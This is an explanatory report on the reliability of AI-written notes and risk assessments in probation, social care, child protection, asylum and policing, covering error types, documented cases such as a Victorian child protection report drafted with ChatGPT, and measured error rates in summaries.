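# AI-Written Risk Assessments in Case Decisions: Reliability and Oversight

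## What is a free-text risk assessment, and where does AI now write one?

A free-text risk assessment is a prose account of harm that a person may do or suffer. It covers what may happen, how likely it is, why, and what would make it less likely. Probation officers write these assessments about people awaiting sentence, social workers about children and adults who need care, and prison staff about new arrivals. Judges, parole boards and agencies use them in case decisions, which are official decisions about one person or family, such as bail, a sentence, parole, the removal of a child or a care package.

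Language models, which are AI systems that generate text from a prompt and any accompanying documents, now write some of this prose. Given the transcript of a forty-minute probation meeting, a model can write a half-page note in seconds. It is hard to say whether that note is already part of a risk assessment.

The person who writes the assessment usually does not make the decision. In England and Wales, a probation officer writes a pre-sentence report and the court passes sentence. The Sentencing Act 2026 keeps this division. It created a presumption that courts will suspend many short prison sentences, except where the court finds a significant risk of harm to a particular individual. The Probation Service (2026) explained in a briefing note that its reports will make no recommendation on this exception. Officers still assess risks, behaviours and needs, and the court decides whether the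 exception applies.

Formally, then, the text only informs decisions, but in practice it can carry much more weight, partly because later officials reuse it. In Canada, prison staff draw on scores of official documents to write a "criminal profile report" on each federal prisoner at intake. The report affects which programmes the prisoner can join and their chance of parole. Defence lawyer Nora Demnati told the Toronto Star that it "will have an impact on everything else that comes" (Ramzy, 2026, *Carney government testing use of AI in prisons to create profile reports of offenders*).

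### Three ways of judging risk

Officials had three ways of arriving at a view of someone's risk before language models came along, and all three remain in use.

The oldest way to assess risk is unaided professional judgement. An officer reads the file, interviews the person and forms a view from experience. The officer can take any fact into account, including one that nobody thought of in advance, such as a text message or a remark on the way out. But two officers may give the same fact different weight, and neither can show afterwards how much weight they gave it.

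A statistical, or actuarial, risk tool uses a formula that researchers derive from a large set of past cases. They find the weights on a few coded facts (age, number of convictions, type of offence) that best separate people who reoffended from those who did not. An official enters the same facts about a new person, and the formula turns them into a risk score, which may be a probability or a band. Identical entries always give identical scores, and a fact with no field on the form has no effect on the score.

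In structured professional judgement, a professional rates every item on a fixed list of risk factors, say as absent, partly present or present, and then forms an overall judgement without combining the ratings in a formula. The list makes the professional less likely to forget to ask about drinking or threats, for instance. A person still does the final weighing, and most of the disagreement between professionals remains at that step.

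Real systems mix these methods. The main one in England and Wales, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), dates from 2002. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, classes it as a structured actuarial framework and notes that it contains no AI. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, relying on the prison and probation service's own account, describes it as a combination of structured professional judgement and prediction algorithms. Both descriptions seem fair, because officers assess changeable matters such as accommodation, employability and relationships, and a formula produces scores. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week, according to figures from January 2025. The results inform decisions on bail, sentence, type of prison and access to education.

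### Mr A as a number, a band and a narrative

Mr A, a fictitious man of 34, has assaulted a former partner. He has two earlier convictions, has a job, and has moved out of the home the couple shared. An agency could describe his risk to a court in any of three forms.

The first is a number, a 26% chance of reoffending within two years. The formula uses a few coded facts about Mr A, and 26% is the rate at which people with similar facts reoffended in the past. Whether 26% is high depends on the base rate, which is the share of a wider population, such as everyone on probation, who reoffend in the same period. Mr A's risk is slightly below average if the base rate is 30%, but more than twice the average if it is 10%.

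An advantage of a numerical score is that people can check it against outcomes, at least over many cases. One check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 26 of every 100 people who score 26% will reoffend. Another is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 orders 70 in 100 such pairs correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. A tool can pass one check and fail the other. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated tool would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but Mr A would score 13% and the probabilities would be too low. Calibration can also worsen over time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite Ministry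 of Justice research from 2024 on the need to revalidate the English tools as patterns of offending change.

The number leaves out nearly everything a court would want to know about this man. "Reoffending" might mean a shop theft. The 26% does not identify a likely victim, and if the form has no field for a change of address, his moving out has not changed the figure.

The second form is a band, such as "medium". Bands are easy to act on because an agency can attach a level of supervision to each, and readers don't have to interpret a percentage. But bands discard information the agency already had. If "medium" runs from 25% to 49%, Mr A is just above "low", yet he gets the same label as a man at 48%, whose risk is nearly twice his.

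The third form is a narrative:

> Mr A assaulted his former partner in the home they then shared, and he has two earlier convictions. A further assault on her within the next two years is a real possibility, most likely when the two are alone and arguing about the separation. He has since moved out, so there are fewer occasions for conflict, and steady work gives him a reason to comply with supervision. The risk would rise if he moved back or lost his job, and a no-contact condition would lower it.

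The narrative identifies who might be harmed, in what situation, and what could be done about it. If the court has to decide whether there is a significant risk of harm to a particular individual, only the narrative addresses that question. It can also include facts that no form has a field for.

But readers may take "a real possibility" to mean 10% or 50%, so nobody can test its calibration. The four sentences also contain about a dozen claims. Five are factual (the assault, where it happened, the convictions, the move and the job), and someone could check them in the case record, meaning the notes, recordings, reports and forms on which the assessment should rest. The others are judgements about cause and likelihood, and several depend on those facts. If Mr A has moved back in, the third sentence is wrong and the fourth describes something that has already happened, but the prose reads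 just as well. A score can also rest on factual errors, but the number of fields on the form limits how many.

### Recording, drafting and judging

AI can have three roles in this process. It can record and summarise, by transcribing a meeting, condensing it into a note or finding old entries in a file. It can draft a full assessment for the professional to edit. Or it can judge the risk, by supplying a score, a risk band or a sentence such as "a further assault is a real possibility".

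Policy tends to treat AI note-taking as clerical. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND report for the Council on Criminal Justice in the United States, sorts AI tools by function. It places record keeping, scheduling and training among the tasks that have limited direct effects on liberty and a comparatively low risk of unequal treatment, and risk assessment at the other end of the scale. It recommends strict validation and oversight for high-stakes uses and a streamlined approach for routine administration. The streamlined approach is sensible for a scheduling program. Applying it to a note-taker in a probation office depends heavily on counting only direct effects, because the risk assessment is made from the notes, which can therefore affect liberty indirectly.

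Suppose Mr A mentions in a supervision meeting going back to the house on Sunday to fetch some tools. The model condenses the meeting to half a page about his job, his new flat and his appointments, and leaves out the visit. Nobody asked for a risk judgement, but deciding what to leave out of a note about a man who assaulted his former partner is one, whether a person or a model does it. The colleague who takes over the case next month and writes an assessment from the notes will state in good faith that Mr A has moved out and has fewer occasions for conflict.

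The officer who held the meeting could have caught this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it leaves out. An officer shows it by hearing about the Sunday visit and then approving a fluent note that doesn't mention it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect heavy workloads, which are also the main reason for buying the tools, to make the tendency worse.

In some places, official practice already includes using AI tools to draft as well as record. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress report on the ministry's AI projects, describes a pilot in the courts in which a tool turns recorded interviews into structured draft notes. Practitioners review the notes, which then serve as one of several inputs to the pre-sentence report. The ministry classes the pilot as a way to free staff from administrative burdens, but says it may also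 lead to better-informed sentencing decisions. To do that, the tool would presumably have to influence those decisions.

Search has a similar effect. Probation staff in England and Wales add more than 40 million entries a year to their case management system, Delius. Since October 2025 its search function has matched meaning as well as exact words, so a search for "fire" also finds "arson" and "burn". In the Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026), one member of staff praises the new search because "it cut down that need to have to read everything". This helps an officer who has just inherited a file with thousands of entries, but what the officer learns about the person then depends on which words the officer thought to type and which entries the software ranked first. Another user called the search "pretty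 much instant, if the information is there", but an empty result does not show whether the information is missing from the file or the search failed to find it.

An officer who uses none of these tools may still work from AI-written text. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that the Leveson Review of the criminal courts in England and Wales recommended AI summaries for police and prosecution case files, which could change how much information reaches the person writing a pre-sentence report.

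### How far use has spread

The largest documented deployment is Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice built in-house for probation in England and Wales. It transcribes supervision meetings and writes structured summaries. After a pilot in 2025, it went to all probation officers in early 2026. The ministry's usage releases, *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), report over 150,000 summarised meetings between 7 October 2025 and 12 February 2026. The ministry later reported over 800,000 by 2 June and over 1.2 million by 29 July, and the *AI Action Plan Explorer* gives over 1.5 million by 14 September.

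That works out at roughly 6,300 meetings a day from February to September, or three to four a week for each of the about 12,000 officers who have the tool. These figures count use, and the July figures came with no measure of how accurate the summaries were. When the *Explorer* appeared, the ministry was still working on its entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British government's scheme for publishing how public bodies use such tools.

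Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS) is due to replace OASys. It will draw on statistical reoffending data to produce risk assessments, risk management plans and sentence plans. In October 2025 a minister told Parliament that a small group of practitioners in four regions was testing ARNS and that elements of it would roll out from March 2026 (Ministry of Justice, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). The UK government's roadmap for digital services records a national launch of the sentence-plan part in April 2026. In July, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues wrote that OASys was still scheduled to be replaced at some point in 2026, and there is no public sign that the replacement is complete. ARNS is not a language model, but the ministry expects it to provide the digital infrastructure for adding more AI later.

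Social workers in some UK councils use AI note-takers in the same way. The tool records a visit or call and drafts the case note, which the social worker then edits. These notes contain errors, some of them serious. The Immigration and Asylum Chamber now uses a version of the transcription software nationally to turn evidence, arguments and oral decisions into structured notes for the judge deciding the case.

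Canada has gone further towards drafting, though only in a test. Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons, paid the consultancy Accenture $123,000 for a trial on the criminal profile reports from February to the end of May 2026. Accenture worked with anonymised sample documents or artificial ones, and the agency told the Star that nobody had used the tool in a real case. The agency described the tool's purpose as helping staff with document review, analysis and "information extraction", which fits the first role. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), reporting for the Anadolu news agency, described it as help with drafting the reports. Extracting information and drafting may differ little when the job is to condense scores of documents into one profile.

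Critics of the trial disagreed about the main danger. Jennifer Evans, of the consultancy PatternPulse AI, argued that errors are inevitable, spread from one document to the next, and are worst for names and other specific details. Howard Sapers, Canada's ombudsman for federal prisoners from 2004 to 2016, was more worried about errors already in the files. He had often received complaints about outdated information, and a system that copies an outdated fact into a new report can lead to someone being denied parole, a lower security level or a place on a useful programme. This problem seems harder to fix through engineering, since a model could reproduce the record perfectly and still cause this harm. The agency conceded that the test's limited scope had "constrained" its ability to look for bias, and that going further would need more comprehensive testing.

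It expected to finish its evaluation by the end of June 2026 and had not yet made a final decision. The result does not appear to be public.

Neither the Ministry of Justice nor Correctional Service Canada describes its language models as filling the third role, judging risk. Where agencies do use software to judge risk, it still produces a number or a category. Since 2019, all prisons in England and Wales have had access to a tool that uses a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents they will be involved in over the coming year. Michigan planned to start testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, with technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. A prisoner's classification affects how freely they can move and which activities are open to them. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate,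 but Cartwright (2026) observed in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at that figure.

Pressure is growing in England and Wales to use AI for more than taking notes. The Independent Sentencing Review of 2025 proposed AI tools to help determine whether someone is suitable for a community sentence, and an AI assistant to write rehabilitation plans and predict breaches. Language models that take notes well would not necessarily judge risk accurately.

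### The case for using it

The argument for these tools starts with workload. The courts have a backlog, the prisons are crowded, and the Sentencing Act 2026 will send more people, including more high-risk people, to an already strained probation service. Typing notes takes up time that officers could spend with the people the notes are about.

The time the tools save is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, published in October 2026, gives the government's estimate of the savings from Justice Transcribe as around 450,000 hours a year. The usage releases rest on a "broad operational assumption" of ten minutes saved per meeting, which the ministry itself calls illustrative. Saving 450,000 hours at that rate would take 2.7 million meetings a year, and the pace from February to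 September 2026 comes to about 2.3 million, so the estimate is roughly right if the ten-minute assumption holds. The ministry did try to measure the time saved by the new search function. It found only small changes in the time staff lost to repeated searches, and relied instead on interviews and observation, in which most users reported less effort.

Fuller records may turn out to be the better argument. Probation staff told the auditors that their notes had improved and that they engaged better with people when they were not writing. This is plausible: an officer taking notes by hand also leaves things out, and a transcript gives a reviewer something to check the note against. (McClory-Tiarks and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that for some officers taking notes by hand is part of how they engage.)

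Another argument for using AI is consistency, since officers differ in what they record and how they phrase it, while a single tool imposes one structure. Canada's public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, went further, suggesting that a neutral system might deal with individual biases better than people do. His concern about human bias had some basis, since the auditor general had just found that the prison service failed to remove barriers that persistently disadvantage certain groups of offenders. Demnati called the idea "a bit naive". A model that works from files those same people wrote starts with their biases, and any bias it adds will affect every report.

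All of these gains are net of checking, and someone else may have to do the checking. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to generate witness statements. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that the officers who took the statements saved time, but disclosure officers and prosecutors had more work because they had to disclose every version the tool produced.

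## How does AI produce the text, and where do errors enter?

How much checking a draft needs depends on what can go wrong before the officer sees it. A risk assessment written with a language model's help goes through roughly eight steps, from recording a meeting to reusing the signed text in a later assessment. Most systems cover only some of these steps. Justice Transcribe stops at a summary of one meeting, whereas the Canadian trial started from a stack of official documents. The steps are still connected in practice, because today's meeting summary becomes one of the documents that someone will condense next year.

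### From the meeting to the file

Suppose Mr A's probation officer uses an AI tool to record a supervision meeting and write the note. These tools mostly work from sound, so anything the officer sees, such as a bruised hand, gets into the note only if someone mentions it or the officer adds it afterwards.

The microphone also picks up sound that has nothing to do with the case. Police in Heber City, Utah, tested Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon that transcribes camera audio and has a language model write the incident report. One draft described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog*. The officer editing the report caught this obvious error. Police departments defend Draft One on the grounds that it outputs only what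 is on the recording, but the frog sentence met that standard because the words came from the film's audio. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the result could have been a believable sentence about a weapon.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into words, and a process called diarisation labels who said what. A single missing word, such as the "never" in "I never threatened her", can matter a great deal, and so can a wrong label. If the officer reads aloud "I wanted to scare her" from Mr A's old police statement, and Mr A replies that it wasn't like that, software that attributes the first line to Mr A adds a new admission to the transcript. These errors probably affect some speakers more than others. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, pointed to academic evidence that such tools can do worse with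 some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't English. He was speaking in a CELCIS webinar for people who work in children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

Some systems put the raw transcript through a language model that corrects spelling, grammar and speaker labels. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) describe this use in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, their study of the risks of language models in policing. The corrected transcript is easier to read, but the model may turn a garbled sentence, which would have alerted the officer to a transcription error, into a clean sentence that nobody said.

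A full assessment needs more than one transcript, and Mr A's file may hold thousands of entries, so the relevant ones have to be selected. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the file for passages that match the request and gives only those to the model. This makes invented content less likely, but Calder and colleagues note that it can still occur, for example when the search fails to find the right document. Even an accurate summary of the retrieved passages can be badly out of date if the search returns last year's address and misses last month's police call-out. A reviewer who compares the draft with those passages won't detect the problem, because every sentence will match.

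The model receives the documents, a prompt telling it what to write, and often a template of headings. The person who signs the assessment may not have written the prompt or the template. Magic Notes, which 85 UK councils use, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions from prompts the council has agreed, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

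A template can cause errors by itself. Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks that language models could take on within five years. One is answering the questions on a risk form, such as the police's Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment, from the transcript of an interview with a victim. If the form asks about threats to kill and nobody raised the subject in the interview, the right answer is "not asked". If the model writes "no" instead, the answer is much more reassuring, and a reader of the finished form can't tell it from a "no" that the victim gave. A heading such as "protective factors" creates a similar pressure, because a model may write something under it even when it finds nothing relevant.

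The model then generates the text one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the prompt, the documents and its own text so far. The summaries are often good because the documents usually make the true continuation the likely one. Errors are probably more common where a case departs from the usual pattern, since the words that normally come next are then false.

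Magic Notes transcribes conversations, but it also reduces an hour's conversation to half a page and suggests what should happen next. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of it as a dictaphone and a typist in one, which seems right for the transcript but not for the summary or suggestions. Lawyers made a similar point in an opinion on two AI tools that the British Home Office uses in asylum cases. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, they stressed that the tools "create new text" for the official to consider "rather than simply indexing or organising the existing source information".

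Next, the officer edits the draft and signs it. Editing removes errors but can also add them, for instance when someone shortens "Mr A says he has moved out" to "Mr A has moved out". In Phoenix, Arizona, where police are testing Draft One until the end of 2026, officers must correct each draft and attest that it is accurate before it can enter the records system. According to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio*, each draft contains a deliberate error for the officer to find. Once signed, the text becomes the officer's own account. A judge who reads it later usually can't tell which sentences the officer wrote and which the officer left unchanged. If the agency has deleted the recording by then, nobody can check the text against what people said.

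The signed text then becomes source material for later documents. In England and Wales, the risk assessment in the pre-sentence report may inform which category of prison a person goes to, and a parole decision involves assessing the risk again. Copying can make a claim look better supported than it is. The claim that Mr A has moved out may appear in three documents only because it was copied from the first into the other two.

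Medical researchers have begun to test what happens when one model works from another's notes. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026; title shortened) examines AI-written notes that are bloated or that state diagnoses too readily. In its tests with the model Gemma 4, distorted summaries received almost the same general quality scores as neutrally reworded controls, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. An agency that monitored only scores like these would probably not notice the distortion.

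### The kinds of error

An unsupported statement is one that the case record contradicts or does not support. An omission is a fact in the record that bears on the risk but is missing from the assessment. Unsupported statements, omissions, and distortions of emphasis or reasoning are material errors if they could change the decision. The frog was an unsupported statement but almost certainly not a material error.

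These terms are enough for counting mistakes, but finding them is easier if we also divide them by the step at which they enter. The examples below imagine different things Mr A's record might contain.

| Kind of error | In the record | In the assessment | Where it tends to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about alcohol | "Mr A has struggled with drink" | Generation |
| Reversal of meaning | "I never threatened her" | "Mr A has threatened her" | Speech recognition, generation |
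| Wrong speaker | The officer reads out an old statement | Mr A admits wanting to scare her | Speaker labelling |
| Omission | He went back to the house on Sunday | No mention of the visit | Document selection, generation |
| Changed severity | He punched her twice in the face | "A physical altercation occurred" | Generation, editing |
| Inference written as fact | He came late to three meetings | "Mr A has disengaged from supervision" | Generation, editing |
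| Outdated fact | He lost his job in May | "Steady employment" | Document selection, reuse |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Repeated assaults and a recent unplanned visit | "The risk is therefore low" | Generation |

Reversal may be the most dangerous of these, because the false sentence has the right people, the right topic and nearly the right words. Australian police found an example while testing Draft One on a past case, which ABC News reported in October 2026. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts that the draft claimed someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. According to the reviewing officer, the woman had said on camera that there were "no threats or anything like that".

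The error could have come from the transcript, if the software dropped the word "no", or from generation, if the model wrote the sentence that usually accompanies a mention of a hidden gun. The officer caught it, and one error in a test isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But it would have mattered in a live case, because an earlier death threat from an armed person would weigh heavily in almost any bail decision.

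Such errors can also hurt the people whose case they seem to strengthen. Calder and colleagues point out that if a model adds content to a witness statement, prosecutors may charge someone on evidence that was too weak. If the case was already strong and the defence spots the addition, the court may doubt a truthful witness. The woman in the Australian case could have been asked why she had changed her story, even though she hadn't.

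Changes in severity are harder to classify as errors, because every summary involves a choice of words. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), three models rewrote human-written clinical notes in shorter, more general terms. Mental processes ranked second among the kinds of concept they dropped. It is worrying if the same happens in risk assessments, which depend heavily on what people intended, believed or feared. A general term can be accurate and still hide how serious an event was. "A physical altercation" can describe a shove or a strangling, but most of the risk to Mr A's former partner depends on which it was.

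Researchers also disagree about whether a model's inferences count as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that researchers who count every statement without a literal source as a "hallucination" (the usual term for content that a model makes up) are mistaking clinical reasoning for fabrication. This seems fair for medicine, where a note without inferences would be of little use. It is less persuasive for risk assessments. "Mr A seems to be losing interest in supervision" might be a good inference from three late arrivals, but the court needs to know that it is an inference, who made it and what it is based on. It would be awkward to have to tell the court that the model made the inference and the officer just left it in.

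### A child protection report in Victoria

The best-documented case is from the Australian state of Victoria. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), spent months establishing how text from ChatGPT reached a children's court. It published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

In or around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a Protection Application Report, in which a worker sets out the risks to a child and the parents' capacity to keep the child safe. The department needed the report to obtain a final court order for a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of learning of the charges, staff had judged the child to be at unacceptable risk, and the court had made interim orders removing the child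 from the parents' care.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to generate the report, to save time and make the writing more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. But the worker denied entering personal information and claimed to have removed names and identifying details. Neither the department nor OVIC could check this, because an employer can see that someone visited the ChatGPT website but not what they typed there. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other personal information. Colleagues recalled the worker typing in clients' names when demonstrating the tool, and OVIC doubted that someone trying to save time would remove every identifying detail and then put them all back.

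One passage of the report stated that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. A later passage described the same doll as a notable strength of the family, citing the parents' provision of "age-appropriate toys" as evidence of their efforts to support the child's development. The report also referred to "alleged misconduct", a phrase the department thought minimised sexually deviant and violent behaviour.

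OVIC attributed the doll passage to ChatGPT's failure to understand the context. The report already contained the fact that should have ruled the passage out. The template may also have contributed. Reports of this type cover family strengths and protective factors, and a model filling that section from notes about these parents would have had little to use except a toy. This is a guess, since OVIC never saw the prompts.

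The worker claimed to check and modify ChatGPT's output, but did not notice the doll. The team manager also missed it when reviewing and signing off the report. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department read the report and was concerned about its unusual language and whether the risk assessment was adequate. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and alerted the child protection office. The department withdrew the report and submitted a replacement. OVIC found that the faulty version had not changed any decision about the child.

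Odd language helped expose the report, but reviewers can no longer rely on that clue. In Dumfries and Galloway, Morgan wants line managers to check that records are personal to the child and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". That's a reasonable aim, but the Victorian lawyer might well have missed the doll if the prose around it had been plain. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one would probably not make this mistake if given both facts. It still could if a search of the file returned the toy but missed the allegation.

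The worker admitted also using ChatGPT for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports, and colleagues had known about it for at least three or four months. Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. In 100 of them, about one in eight, they found signs that someone may have used ChatGPT to draft documents. The signs included American spelling and gushing descriptions, such as one person's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing".

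The figure of 100 is uncertain because reviewers often could not tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, a known problem in that unit, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. No other member of the team admitted using the tool. The department judged that none of the other cases affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the one involving the doll, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples.

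One of the samples describes a family home in close detail, including empty pizza boxes, a musty smell and mildew on the bathroom walls. OVIC lists it only as an unusual description, and the worker may have seen all of this. But if the worker typed something like "house cluttered and dirty" and ChatGPT added the mildew, a court considering neglect would have been reading invented evidence. A reader could not tell from the text alone which had happened.

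On 3 September 2024, OVIC's deputy commissioner, Rachel Dixon, served a compliance notice on the department. The notice required the department to direct child protection staff not to use ChatGPT or similar tools, block 15 named services, keep looking for new ones to block, and prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The blocks had to run from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. The department also had to send OVIC four reports on how well the blocks were working, the last in September 2026.

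The department accepted that it had breached the state's privacy principles on data quality and data security, but it called the incident isolated and maintained that its staff did not use generative AI widely. OVIC was not convinced. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer wrote to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

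The two years are now over. OVIC does not appear to have published the four monitoring reports or announced an extension. In August 2026, its web page on the investigation was marked as last updated in September 2024. The notice allowed the department to apply to have the blocks lifted early if it had better controls, and OVIC accepted that models might become better at understanding context. It is unclear whether Victoria's child protection staff can use these tools today.

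### What social workers have seen

The Victorian worker used a public chatbot that the employer had not provided. British councils buy purpose-built note-takers, but these produce errors too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* (2026) is the main study of these tools. Its researchers worked across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Bruff reports 39 interviews. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers who buy or evaluate them and experts from industry and universities.

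In the most serious example, a social worker found that an AI-generated record described someone as having suicidal thoughts, although nobody had discussed this in the conversation. The social worker deleted the passage before the record reached the council's system. If it had stayed, it could have entered later assessments as part of the person's history, and the person's denial could easily have looked like concealment.

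Interviewees mentioned fabricated text several times. They also described misspelt names and names of the wrong people, and in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) mentions "gibberish" around names. Some errors were closer to omissions. Records described the weather or the family's pets when the social worker wanted them to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting the wording.

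Recording can also affect what people say. Social workers described children who were uncomfortable with a recording device because of bad experiences in police interviews. Other social workers would not use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia. If a child says less because of the device, the summary can match the recording exactly and still leave out important information.

These interviews are good evidence that such errors happen, but poor evidence of how often. The researchers grouped responses by theme, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) notes, which shows the range of problems but not how common each one is. Interviewees could also describe only errors that somebody had noticed. According to Bruff, none of them said that errors were getting into their own records, because they felt confident of catching them, but some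 worried about apparent AI errors in colleagues' work. Those colleagues would presumably also have said that they caught their own errors. Some people spent about two minutes on checking and others so long that the tool saved them no time, so they probably weren't all equally good at it.

On the other hand, there is little reason to think the interviewees exaggerated the errors. Parker describes the social workers as overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools, and Bruff notes that even the keenest users reported errors. A study commissioned by Beam, which sells Magic Notes, also found time savings and better engagement with people. Its participants still complained that the summaries contained inaccuracies and "assumptions" (presumably inferences written as fact) that took time to edit. Parker suspects that social workers would find a slight but persistent gender bias harder to spot than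 a plainly false statement.

### Measured error rates

Few error rates have been measured, and the most relevant one comes from asylum cases. In the Home Office's pilot of Asylum Case Summarisation, a language model summarised the transcript of an applicant's interview for the official handling the claim. The pilot aimed to reduce the time officials spend analysing transcripts, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

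Technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before anyone used it in the pilot. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The Home Office removed those summaries, and officials handled the cases in the usual way. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them.

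The 9% is the share of summaries with at least one fault that the specialists thought worth acting on. It combines false statements with omissions, and it does not show how many of the faults could have changed a decision. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper by a digital rights campaign group, also objects that nobody knows how the errors are spread across nationalities, languages or levels of complexity. If most of them came from one-fifth of interviews, say those with the hardest interpreting, the rate for those applicants could be 30% or 40% while the average stayed at 9%.

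In the pilot, specialists also read everything first, a safeguard that would be expensive to keep. In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office makes sure that caseworkers do not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. The minister, Alex Norris, began his reply by stressing that the tool keeps a "human in the loop" and cannot decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). That point doesn't address whether the person making the decision has a faulty summary.

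When officials reuse text, a 9% error rate per summary can make a file much more likely to contain an error. Suppose Mr A's next assessment draws on ten meeting summaries, each with an independent 9% chance of being faulty. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.91 to the power of 10, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one is faulty is about 61%. Nobody has shown that the asylum figure applies to probation, and real errors are probably not independent, because a tool that transcribes Mr A's speech wrongly once may well do so every time.

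Medicine has more data, and its results on omissions are much worse. *OmitEHR* (2026) used software to list facts from patients' records that 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays might wrongly have left out. Two board-certified clinicians independently judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, 250 in all. At least one clinician considered 141 of them (56%) clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28%). In 24 of the 25 summaries, both agreed on at least one such omission.

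The asylum and hospital figures measure different things, so the tenfold gap between them is unlikely to reflect quality alone. The Home Office's specialists judged whether a summary was good enough to use, while the clinicians judged whether each fact on a list should have been included. The result also depends on how one searches for omissions. The researchers tried a second method, which used a language model as judge, on the same 25 summaries. In only 12 summaries did the clinicians agree that at least one of the method's top ten candidates was an omission. An agency using that method alone would have concluded that about half of its summaries had no serious gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this weakness "omission blindness".

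Of the 141 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed, the clinicians also disagreed about 70. Any summary has to leave things out, and trained people differ on what matters. There is no obvious reason to expect probation officers to agree more about what belongs in a note on Mr A.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* cites an earlier evaluation of models writing clinical notes, which found hallucination (invented or unsupported content) at rates of 15% to 35%, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task. It adds that such studies typically use strict criteria, under which a sensible inference can count as a hallucination. The true rate of harmful invention is therefore probably lower, though these figures don't show by how much. Newer models should also do better than those evaluated.

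To tell whether AI makes records worse, we would need to compare these figures with the error rate for notes people write without it, but no such rate seems to have been published for probation or social care. Parker acknowledges that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of a stretched social worker. This could easily be true, since the Victorian reviewers found plenty of weak work that they couldn't attribute to ChatGPT.

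The evaluation of Hertfordshire Constabulary's witness-statement tool came closest to a fair test. It compared the quality of statements written by officers with that of statements generated by the tool. According to Calder and colleagues, however, the two sets came from different material, so an easier batch of cases could account for any difference. A fair test would use the same recorded meetings for both, with officers writing their notes as they normally do and the tool summarising the recording. Reviewers who didn't know which was which would then count the material errors in each. The Ministry of Justice would be well placed to run such a test because Justice Transcribe is in use across probation.

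## How well do language models judge risk, and do their stated reasons explain the judgement?

A model could summarise Mr A's file without error and still misjudge how dangerous he is. Suppose his probation officer gives a model the whole file and asks for a rating. The model answers "medium", citing his steady job and his move out of the house. The rating is inaccurate if men the model rates "medium" reoffend much more often than the label suggests. The rating could also be accurate but the reasons misleading, if the model would still have rated him "medium" had he been unemployed and living in the house.

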